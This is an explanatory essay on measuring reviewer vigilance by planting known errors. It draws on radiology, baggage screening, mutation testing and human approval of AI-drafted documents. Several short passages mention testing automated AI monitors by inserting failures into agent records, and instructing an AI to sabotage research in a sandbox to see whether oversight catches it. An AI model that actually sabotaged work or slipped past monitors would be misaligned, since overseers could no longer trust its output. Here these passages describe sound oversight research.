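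An AI reviewer can also work alongside a person. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that carries out research projects and records each step in detail. A second AI, the audit agent, answers questions about that record. To test whether the audit agent helps people find errors, the researchers inserted false statements into a machine-written paper and gave eight people an hour to review it. All eight had the paper and the code behind it, and four also had the audit agent and the full record.

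The four people with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the four without it. Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many, but the ratio is very fragile because the group without the agent made only one catch in total. One more would have halved the ratio to seven.

The difference in catches, 14 against one, is large enough to suggest that the help was real. But the group with the agent also had records that the other group never saw, and some of the planted errors may have contradicted only those records. In a separate test without people, the auditing model picked out altered claims from a list. It scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them, on a scale where 1 means it flagged every altered claim and nothing else. Giving both groups of people the records would show how much the agent itself contributes.

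Most of the findings people reported matched no planted error (19 of 33 in the group with the agent, and 20 of 21 in the other). These could be false alarms or real errors that nobody planted. The agent did raise some false alarms. In one session it reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure in the paper that contradicted it.

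## Why detection rates differ and whether they apply to real errors

The share of planted errors that people catch ranges from about one in eight to nearly nine in ten, depending on the experiment. The rate can change even when the errors stay the same. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the same cancers.

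| Material and study | Planted errors | Did reviewers know they might be tested? | Share caught | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscript (Godlee and colleagues) | 8 | No | 25% | No |
| Journal manuscripts (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 major and 5 minor in each | Knew it was a study | 29–33% of major errors | No |
| Code change (Braz and colleagues, 2022) | 2 | Knew it was a study | 12%, or 54% if told to consider security | No |
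| Spreadsheet (Galletta and colleagues, 1996) | 8 | Yes, asked to find errors | About 50% | Yes |
| AI-drafted replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 1 in each of 4 drafts out of 18 | Knew it was a simulation | About 33% | No |
| X-rays of cabin bags (Riz à Porta and colleagues) | 1 in a few bags per hundred | Yes, but not when | 88% | No |
| Mammograms at work (Evans and colleagues) | Cancer in 50 of 100 added cases | Had joined a study, but recognised no added case | 70% | Yes |
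| Mammograms in the laboratory (Evans and colleagues) | Cancer in 50 of 100 cases | Yes | 88% | Yes |

An average of these figures would mean little, because another airport study would raise it and another study of security flaws would lower it. The tasks are also quite different. A screener decides whether one image contains a threat, while a journal reviewer has to find and report nine separate faults in a long paper. Since most of the studies did not measure false alarms, some of the higher rates may partly come from reviewers who flag a lot.

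### Difficulty, omissions, time and expertise

Much of the variation in detection rates comes from differences between errors. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, the same people caught between 2% and 58% of the errors, depending on the kind. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* tested whether misses are random lapses, which a second look would often correct, by showing people the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, when chance would predict 6.8%. In another, repeated misses were no more common than chance would predict. So some targets are persistently hard to see, and an investigator who plants many errors of that kind will measure a low detection rate even among good reviewers.

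A planted error can also be easy to catch for a reason that doesn't apply to real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 airport screeners examine images with and without planted threats. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the objects around them were detected 6.5 percentage points more often. Threats in an unlikely position, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, were not measurably easier to detect. Odd angles affected about one image in six, so without them the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%, a much smaller distortion than the number of fake-looking images might suggest.

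Omissions should be harder to catch than wrong statements, and the errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were omissions. The evidence on people is thin and mixed. More than half of Anderson's participants noticed when a formula left out a variable, and Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But in both cases other material contained clues to what was missing, and a journal reviewer may have no such clues when someone has cut a sentence from the methods section.

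More time seems to help less than one would expect. Basili and Selby's slower programmers found no more faults than the faster ones, but they had chosen their own pace. Experiments that make people slow down avoid this problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including one that forced people to respond more slowly and did not raise detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people did not search more thoroughly even when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Knowing the material may help more, at least with simple mistakes. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already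 knew.

The effects of time and expertise are also hard to separate. In a laboratory search task described by Duke University (2013), trained airport screeners were much slower but more careful than students and other civilians. In the spreadsheet and audit experiments, expertise helped most with errors in the reviewer's own field and hardly at all with clerical slips, so a study that recruits accountants and plants misspellings will underrate the accountants.

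### Why people miss rare errors

Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, affects detection even when the errors are identical. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. When rare targets were mixed with more common ones, people still missed 52% of the rarest and 25% of the rarer ones, compared with 11% of the common ones.

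This prevalence effect may occur because people who rarely find anything get worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they become less willing to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from other things, but it made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which can happen when journals prefer striking findings.

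This reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer sees something that may or may not be an error. Let L be how many times likelier that sight is if there is an error than if there isn't, and let p be the prevalence. Reporting it is worthwhile when

L > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, L has to exceed 1 when half the items contain an error, and 99 when 1% do. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who followed this rule would catch 84% of the errors at 50% prevalence but only 10% at 1%. The people in Wolfe's experiment did not become nearly that cautious. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% prevalence returns to 1, and the same reviewer should again catch 84%. So the effect does most harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with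 a bomb or a cancer.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public at 10% and 50% prevalence. They offer another explanation, attributing most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This may fit the meta-analysis better than it appears to, because someone who clicks "nothing there" without really looking misses more targets but also raises fewer false alarms, so a lapse of attention can look like caution in the statistics.

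Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional screeners also miss rare targets, and Caruso's team found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the prevalence effect. The mammography study is the best evidence from ordinary work. The added cases raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little to make cancer seem common. Radiologists at work missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible.

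The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder with what they believe are real patients. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% at work, which would fit the radiologists having become more cautious, though chance could also explain the fall. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 at work. With so few cases, that difference could also be due to chance, but the radiologists may have been less accurate on an ordinary day.

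It is less clear how strong the effect is when reviewers don't learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that gave feedback after every item. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells and spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. People who review documents rarely get an immediate verdict, so they may be less affected. But radiologists presumably don't get one at work either, and they missed more than twice as many cancers there as in the laboratory.

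A particular kind of error can be rare even if errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of searches in a mobile game where players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but if rarity explains even part of the gap, an editor who corrects typing mistakes all day could still overlook the first invented source they have seen in years.

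Evidence on the prevalence effect in reading text is limited and conflicting. According to an account of *Hacking The Human* by Kaspersky, a security company, Sawyer and Hancock gave 33 students emails of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious, and the students were worse at spotting malicious emails when these were rarer. An attempt to replicate this kind of result with real emails, at prevalences from 1% to 20%, found no significant difference in miss rates. A malicious email is quite unlike a wrong figure on page 30 of a report, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the effect on long documents.

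If the effect does apply to documents, a test with many seeds will overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. Radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory session but 30% at work. A reviewer who finds two obvious mistakes on the first page of a test document likewise has good reason to read the rest suspiciously. But a large number of serious errors can also lower the score if reviewers stop early, as Greenhalgh did. The size and direction of the distortion therefore depend on whether the reviewer has to list every fault or only decide whether the document is acceptable.

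### Altered programs and real bugs

Software researchers have studied whether artificial errors can stand in for real ones, using automated tests instead of human reviewers. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a piece of code, each with one small change, such as a plus replaced with a minus. These copies are called mutants. Developers run their automated tests on the mutants, and the tests' detection rate is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

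Most real bugs are more complicated than a swapped sign. The usual defence of mutation testing is the coupling effect, which *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes as the claim that tests that detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. The paper calls this claim well supported, both in theory and in real software.

Andrews and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by comparing how well sets of tests detected mutants, real faults and faults that people had planted by hand. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well the tests detected real faults. The hand-planted faults were less representative and seemed harder to detect than real ones. Musa and colleagues had made the opposite objection to Mills's method, so invented errors can apparently be either easier or harder to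 find than real ones.

Even if mutants were poor imitations of real faults, the two rates could also rise together because tests that run more of a program's code tend to catch more of both. In 2014, Just and colleagues allowed for how much code the tests ran and still found that tests which detected more mutants detected more real faults.

Later work is more cautious. The 2018 comparison cites Patterson and colleagues, who studied methods for deciding which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. The comparison also suggests that tools may spread mutants more evenly through a program than real faults are. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid substitutes in many settings, but warns that the standard changes may over-represent simple slips in arithmetic or logic and under-represent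 faulty algorithms. For deep learning, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as unclear whether mutants resemble real faults at all. Real faults are difficult to collect for comparison, and an earlier team could reproduce only 52% of those in curated datasets.

These studies measure how realistic artificial errors are by checking whether whoever catches more of them also catches more real errors. The same method can be used with human reviewers. The covert tests at Buser's airport applied it to screeners, and the results supported using planted images to rank people but not to estimate how many real threats they catch.

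The coupling effect probably doesn't carry over to human reviewers. It holds for software because a wrong sign and a faulty algorithm can both produce a wrong output, and a test checks only the output. A person reading a document has to recognise each fault directly. Harding and Trotman's staff auditors would have outscored the seniors on planted arithmetic mistakes, but the seniors were better at spotting errors of judgement. Unlike automated tests, people also get tired, can perform differently when faults are rare, and can suspect that a fault is artificial.

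### When reviewers know that errors are planted

Reviewers who know about the seeds might read everything more carefully and so also catch more real errors, or they might only get better at finding seeds. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who looked for a rare letter T among many Ls. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards whether they had found it. The students then found more of the other Ts as well, and false alarms stayed very rare.

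In a second experiment, with 160 students, the target could be a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. The benefit grew with the share of planted targets that matched the real one.

A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students, with one letter making up 80% of the planted targets. Detection rose from 68% to about 76% overall. Planting targets led the students to look earlier at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they still looked at about 17 of the 24 items before deciding that nothing was there. A last experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

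These were students looking for letters, but the result suggests a risk in planting errors in documents. If the planted errors are always wrong numbers, reviewers may learn to check numbers and become no better at noticing a missing exception in a contract. Planted errors that resemble the real ones could improve detection as well as measure it. In the 2013 experiment with airport screeners, detection improved during a set of bags with many threats, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, recommends planted threat images because they make threats seem more common, so screeners keep searching.

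Some evidence is less favourable. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people found no more targets when test cases were added than when two people checked each image. Reminding people what is at stake may not work either. Wolfe argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that we have little voluntary control over how we search for rare things, although *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation can help.

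Knowing that a particular item contains something to find makes an even larger difference. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined 84 breast cancers that radiologists could have noticed on chest scans. Radiologists missed 64.3% of them in the original reports. Three radiologists who reread the scans, knowing that the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer, reached accuracies of 81% to 90%.

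It is unclear whether a general announcement that some errors are planted helps document reviewers catch the real ones. An experiment could settle this by making the announcement to a random half of the reviewers and comparing how many real errors each half finds. If the announcement only increases the number of planted errors found, it has taught reviewers to spot planted errors without helping them find real ones.

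## How to test whether approvers of AI-drafted work review it

No company, ministry, court or legislature is publicly known to have planted errors in AI-drafted documents to test the people who approve them, though some may do so privately. News reports have mostly covered cases where nobody checked. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that two US federal judges issued rulings full of errors in 2025 after failing to verify an AI's output, and that a judge in Kansas later fined three lawyers who had signed off AI-generated documents without checking them.

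Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety risks, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by inserting failures into records of real AI agents' work and measuring what the monitors missed, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper argues that companies should also measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems, because those people are the last check when a monitor fails.

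*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, mentions "mystery shopping" as an optional check, in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. TinyFish published an interview with a fictional member of a hospital team that plants errors in AI-assisted work, so the detection rates in it are not evidence.

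The closest published proposal is the reliance drill, described in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). Someone secretly adds a mistake to an AI's advice, and the user passes by rejecting it. The paper compares this to the fake phishing emails that many companies send to their own staff. It also outlines an experiment with about 150 medical students to test whether drills make people rely less on wrong advice, but it is unclear whether anyone has run the experiment.

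The protocol below is also a proposal. It combines reliance drills with features of the experiments and airport systems in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested the combination.

### Conspicuous and subtle seeds

Suppose Elena approves AI-drafted reports, and her employer wants to know whether she reads them. Assume that someone who reads a passage with a conspicuous seed reports it 90% of the time. The chance that a reader misses three in a row is

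0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three misses are therefore strong evidence that Elena didn't read those passages. Missing subtle seeds is much weaker evidence. If careful readers catch 35% of them, a careful reader has a 27% chance (0.65³) of missing three in a row. It takes seven misses to bring that chance below 5% (0.65⁷ is 4.9%).

These figures give the chance that a reader misses the seeds. The chance that someone who missed them is a reader also depends on how common it is to approve without reading. Suppose one approver in ten never reads anything and so misses every seed. About 99% of the approvers who miss three conspicuous seeds would then be non-readers, but only 29% of those who miss three subtle seeds would be, so an employer who accused the second group of not reading would be wrong about most of them.

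Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the misses are independent, which fails if all the seeds are in one document. If she skips one document in ten, she has a 10% chance of missing three conspicuous seeds in the same document, mostly because she may skip that document. With the seeds in three different documents, the chance is 0.7%. A bad month could still affect all three, so it is best to spread them over the year.

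Catching a conspicuous planted error is much weaker evidence that an approver reviews the work than missing several is that they don't. An approver who reads only one document in three has a 66% chance of catching at least one of three planted errors. The test is good at identifying approvers who read almost nothing, but many who read only some of their documents will pass.

An employer also needs to plant subtle errors, to find out how much people notice when they do read. For a large group, the employer can combine the two results. Suppose the approvers catch 54% of the conspicuous planted errors, and people who actually read a passage catch 90% of the conspicuous errors in it. The approvers must then have read about 54/90, or 60%, of the passages. If they also catch 18% of the subtle errors, they caught about 18/60, or 30%, of those in the passages they read. More time might get them to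 read the other 40%, but they would still miss most subtle errors.

### Choosing the errors

The best source of errors to plant is the organisation's own record of errors in AI drafts, including those approvers corrected and those readers reported later. An organisation without such a record can start from public cases. *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. Deloitte, a consulting firm, confirmed that AI tools had produced wrong citations in a report for the Australian government.

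Invented sources test whether approvers check references. An approver can read every word of a reference list without realising that one of the articles doesn't exist, because finding out takes a search. An invented source is therefore not a conspicuous seed, even if it looks glaring once exposed, and an approver who misses three of them may still have read the document. A budget of €4 million that becomes €40 million in the next sentence is a better conspicuous seed, as is a paragraph about a different client. The error also has to matter, since the accountants in the spreadsheet experiments left misspellings alone because they considered them irrelevant.

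The employer should test each conspicuous seed before using it, because volunteers in the 1993 spreadsheet experiment missed almost half of the supposedly conspicuous errors. At that rate, a reader would miss three in a row 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% if readers caught 90% of them. The employer could ask 30 colleagues to read and summarise the passage, then count how many mention the error. If 27 do, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 97%. Even at 74%, a reader would miss three in a row about 2% of the time.

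Language models can write the errors. Hunter and colleagues show that a short instruction to mislead the user was enough to make GPT-4o mini give a wrong medical answer with a plausible explanation. Using a model saves work, but it may also change other sentences to fit the false one, and any mistakes this adds will stay in the draft because nobody has recorded them. It is safer to let the model suggest errors and have a person insert them.

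Approvers may also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones, like the students who searched for planted letters. This matters less if the planted errors resemble the real ones. The investigator should keep adding new kinds of error and make sure nothing reveals which errors were planted, such as a different font or a late edit in the file's history.

### Planting the seeds

Suppose 50 officials in a ministry each approve 200 AI-drafted documents a year. An internal auditor who reports to none of them plants one known error in each of 300 randomly chosen documents a year, or 3% of the total.

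If the ministry wants to test the official, not the staff who check each draft first, the auditor plants the error after the staff have finished. The auditor should tell the staff afterwards, or they may get the blame for a mistake they didn't make.

A minister who makes hundreds of decisions can't redo the work behind each one, and can fairly expect staff to check the figures. Testing the minister with many wrong footnotes would penalise this sensible division of labour. The ministry should therefore write down what each signature means before it tests anyone. If the minister answers only for the decision, the auditor should plant errors in the summary and the recommendation. The auditor would test staff separately, and a missed error in a footnote would count against the staff who were supposed to check it.

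Some signers can't rely on others in this way. Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* describes a November 2026 ruling in which a Delaware judge fined a senior lawyer $2,500 for a brief with quotations that his AI tool had invented. His firm paid nothing, because it had an AI policy, training for more than 200 people and a rule that an experienced lawyer must check AI output. The judge called the signer's duty to check the work "personal and nondelegable". It would be fair to test such a lawyer on quotations, but a test document is a better choice than a real court filing, where a planted error could do too much damage.

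The auditor can use the documents without planted errors as controls and compare how often each official sends back the two kinds. This identifies anyone who returns nearly everything with a vague request to check the figures. An expert should also judge a sample of the corrections to the controls, because many will fix errors that were already in the draft.

### Keeping seeds from escaping

The auditor records each seed in a register before planting it. An entry might look like this:

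| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Document and version | Grant report 114, version 6 |
| Passage | Page 3, second paragraph |
| Correct text | €4 million |
| Planted text | €40 million |
| Kind of seed | Conspicuous |
| Planted | 3 March, after staff review |
| Removal deadline | 5 March |
| Result | Missed |
| Removal confirmed by | Auditor and deputy |

At least two people need access to the register. If only the auditor has it and falls ill, nobody else will know which documents contain false figures.

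Clicking "approve" on a document with a planted error must not release it. The software should hold the document, tell the official that the error was planted and restore the correct text. The official then confirms the corrected version, because otherwise the ministry would release a text that nobody with authority had approved. Hunter and colleagues similarly suggest a system that stops doctors who answer patients' emails from sending any messages during a drill.

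GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* points out that a good review gives no protection if another version leaves the organisation afterwards. Even if one copy is corrected, an official might email the draft containing the planted error to a colleague or print it for a meeting, so the system should prevent people from downloading or forwarding that draft. The released document should come from a master copy that never contained the planted error, with the official's own corrections added.

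Even a good block will sometimes fail. If it fails for one seed in 1,000, planting 300 a year gives a 26% chance that at least one gets out. If a person also compares every outgoing document with the register, and this check fails just as rarely and for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

Some documents are too dangerous to plant errors in. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend the drills when a message is urgent, and they rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where people would have to practise in a separate training environment. A ministry could likewise keep planted errors out of emergency orders and give the officials who sign them test documents instead.

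### What six seeds per person can show

Each official gets an average of six planted errors a year (200 × 0.03). If one catches three, the detection rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. Differences between officials' scores would therefore mostly reflect chance. The airport screeners needed an average of 214 planted images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. At six a year, an official would need nearly 36 years to receive that many.

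Together, the 50 officials get 300 seeds. If they catch 150, the interval is 44% to 56%, or somewhat wider because results from the same person tend to be alike. That is precise enough for the ministry to know whether its approval step catches most errors or only a few. A change of more than about eight percentage points from one year to the next would probably not be due to chance.

An auditor can still identify an official who doesn't read with only six seeds. If three of the six are conspicuous and the official misses all three, the auditor should ask why. Two misses out of three are not enough, because among 50 officials who all read, one or two would miss that many by chance. Even three misses don't justify a penalty on their own, since among 1,000 officials who all read, one would be expected to miss all three. The auditor could then plant two more conspicuous seeds in that official's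 documents, because someone who reads would miss all five only once in 100,000 times.

Hunter and colleagues would first warn reviewers who miss errors, and send them on a course only if they keep missing them. If many reviewers fail, Hunter and colleagues recommend changing how the organisation works, for instance by adding safeguards or, as a last resort, removing the AI. An official who approves 30 long documents a day may not have time to read them.

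Missing a planted error doesn't by itself show over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following an AI's advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI that builds software, recommends also measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch without AI help. If they catch just as few on their own, they may need training in the subject more than warnings about AI.

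### Consent and the Linux dispute

Planting errors means misleading people about documents they are responsible for. The best-known dispute over such a test involved the Linux operating system. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the people who review changes to its core, the kernel, would notice planted flaws. They submitted the changes under false names and without asking the reviewers for consent. The university's ethics board concluded that the study was not research on human subjects. The researchers said they had made sure that no planted flaw entered the kernel.

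In April 2021 a student from the same research group submitted more poor-quality changes, which he said were based on a new bug-finding tool. The reviewers thought they were another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers, stopped accepting contributions from the university, and developers rechecked more than 400 they had accepted in earlier years. Most were fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a major security conference had already accepted.

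The fake changes caused harm even though their flaws were kept out of the kernel. Reviewers spent time on them, and others then spent far more time rechecking honest changes. Reviewers also could no longer tell a clumsy contribution from a test. An employer who secretly plants errors could create the same suspicion between colleagues, because any real mistake in a draft might look planted.

The ministry can avoid much of this by announcing the test, as airports do. It would tell officials that some documents contain planted errors and who will see the results, but not which documents. The announcement may make them read more carefully, in which case the measured rate won't show how well they reviewed before. This matters little if the tests continue, because officials will then always be reviewing documents that may contain planted errors.

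Employees are also less free to refuse than volunteers in an experiment. Staff representatives should have a say in the rules, and the ministry could promise to publish only group results and not to use individual results in decisions about pay or promotion. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill, partly because people may become anxious or start to reject good advice. They also warn that some people may avoid the drills by using AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

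### Re-reviewing approved drafts

An organisation can also measure detection without deceiving anyone. It saves each AI draft as the approver received it, along with the approved version. Experts who haven't seen the approver's changes search a random sample of the drafts for errors, and the organisation counts how many of those errors the approver corrected. If the experts find 60 errors and the approvers corrected 21 of them, the detection rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 48%.

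The experts have to start from the draft, because the approved version alone can't show what share of the errors the approver caught. The approved version does show how many errors reach the reader, which may matter more to the organisation. Lijo recommends such an audit to compare work done with and without AI, by auditors who don't know which is which.

The experts will also miss some errors, mostly hard ones. As with the overlap formula in software inspection, this makes the approvers look better than they are. If the drafts contained another 20 hard errors that the experts missed, and the approvers corrected two of them, the true detection rate would be 23 out of 80, or 29%, instead of 35%.

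Re-review takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one draft in 20 contains an error, experts have to read about 1,200 drafts to find 60 with errors, which takes 600 hours at half an hour per draft. Re-review is also a poor way to identify a reviewer who approves drafts without reading them, because the few errors in that person's drafts may all have been hard to spot.

An organisation that can run both could use seeds for regular measurement and a smaller re-review to check whether the seeds are realistic. If approvers catch 35% of the subtle seeds but only 15% of the AI's own errors, the seeds are probably too easy. Re-review alone is the better choice where a seed could do serious harm, or where AI drafts already contain so many errors that adding more is unnecessary.

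Re-reviewing can also show when it is safe to stop checking, but this takes many documents. In one of Lijo's examples, checking is worthwhile if more than 0.85% of AI drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

### Reading times and correction rates

Approval software can easily record how long each document stays open. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read, so an official who approves it after one minute has not read it on that screen. The official may have read a printed copy or an earlier version, and it is easy to ask whether they did.

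We learn much less from a long reading time. The document may have stayed open over lunch, and officials who know about the log can leave it open on purpose. Even real reading time is a poor guide to how many errors someone catches, since Basili and Selby's slower programmers found no more faults than the faster ones. But judging reviewers by speed alone would be worse. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the sources and corrects two wrong figures in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. To a manager who looks only at the time taken, the second analyst would seem to have saved more time.

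Another easy measure is how often approvers change a draft. The ICO's guidance recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

Whether it is fair to suspect an official who never changes a draft depends on how often the drafts contain errors. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a careful reader who catches 35% of errors would correct three or four in a year of 200 drafts and would have only a 3% chance of correcting none. An official who made no corrections all year would then deserve a closer look. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the same reader would have a 50% chance of correcting none, so a year without corrections is no cause for suspicion. A high correction rate doesn't show that an official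 catches errors, because the doctors in Biro's simulation often edited a draft and left its error in place.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. One is the share of AI-generated work that contains defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. This resembles re-review, but comparing defect rates across levels of oversight can mislead. If a company reviews its riskiest code most thoroughly, that code may still have the most defects, even though the review removed many of them. To avoid this, the company could choose at random which outputs get a thorough review, or count defects before and after review.

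Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than their other measures of how automation affects oversight. They suggest companies start with easier ones, including surveys about the use of AI in important decisions, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. These would show whether people have time to review and where the rules require review, but not whether reviewers catch errors.

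Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment that is closer to planting known errors. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a separate test environment and count how often the company's oversight systems catch the attempt. The sabotage can't affect real work, but they acknowledge that the artificial setting may make the result less realistic.

A high detection rate is no use if approvers can't act on the errors they find. An official might lack the authority to delay publication, for example. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends checking how often reviewers refer problems to someone more senior and whether they were able to change the outcome. For each planted error an official catches, the auditor could record whether the ministry would have stopped the document.

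### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

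Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Its strictest rule covers certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the rule does not require testing either person's check. Results from planted errors or re-review could still help an organisation show that the people it has put in charge are competent.

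These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). Even then, many AI-drafted documents will remain outside Article 14, because tools for writing policy papers or company reports are unlikely to count as high-risk.

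In Britain, the quality of the review can determine whether a decision counts as human. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiting manager who uses a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but only glances at the red applicants before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, which data protection law restricts. An employer could test for this by adding a few fictional applicants with plainly excellent answers and a red score, then counting how many the manager rejects.
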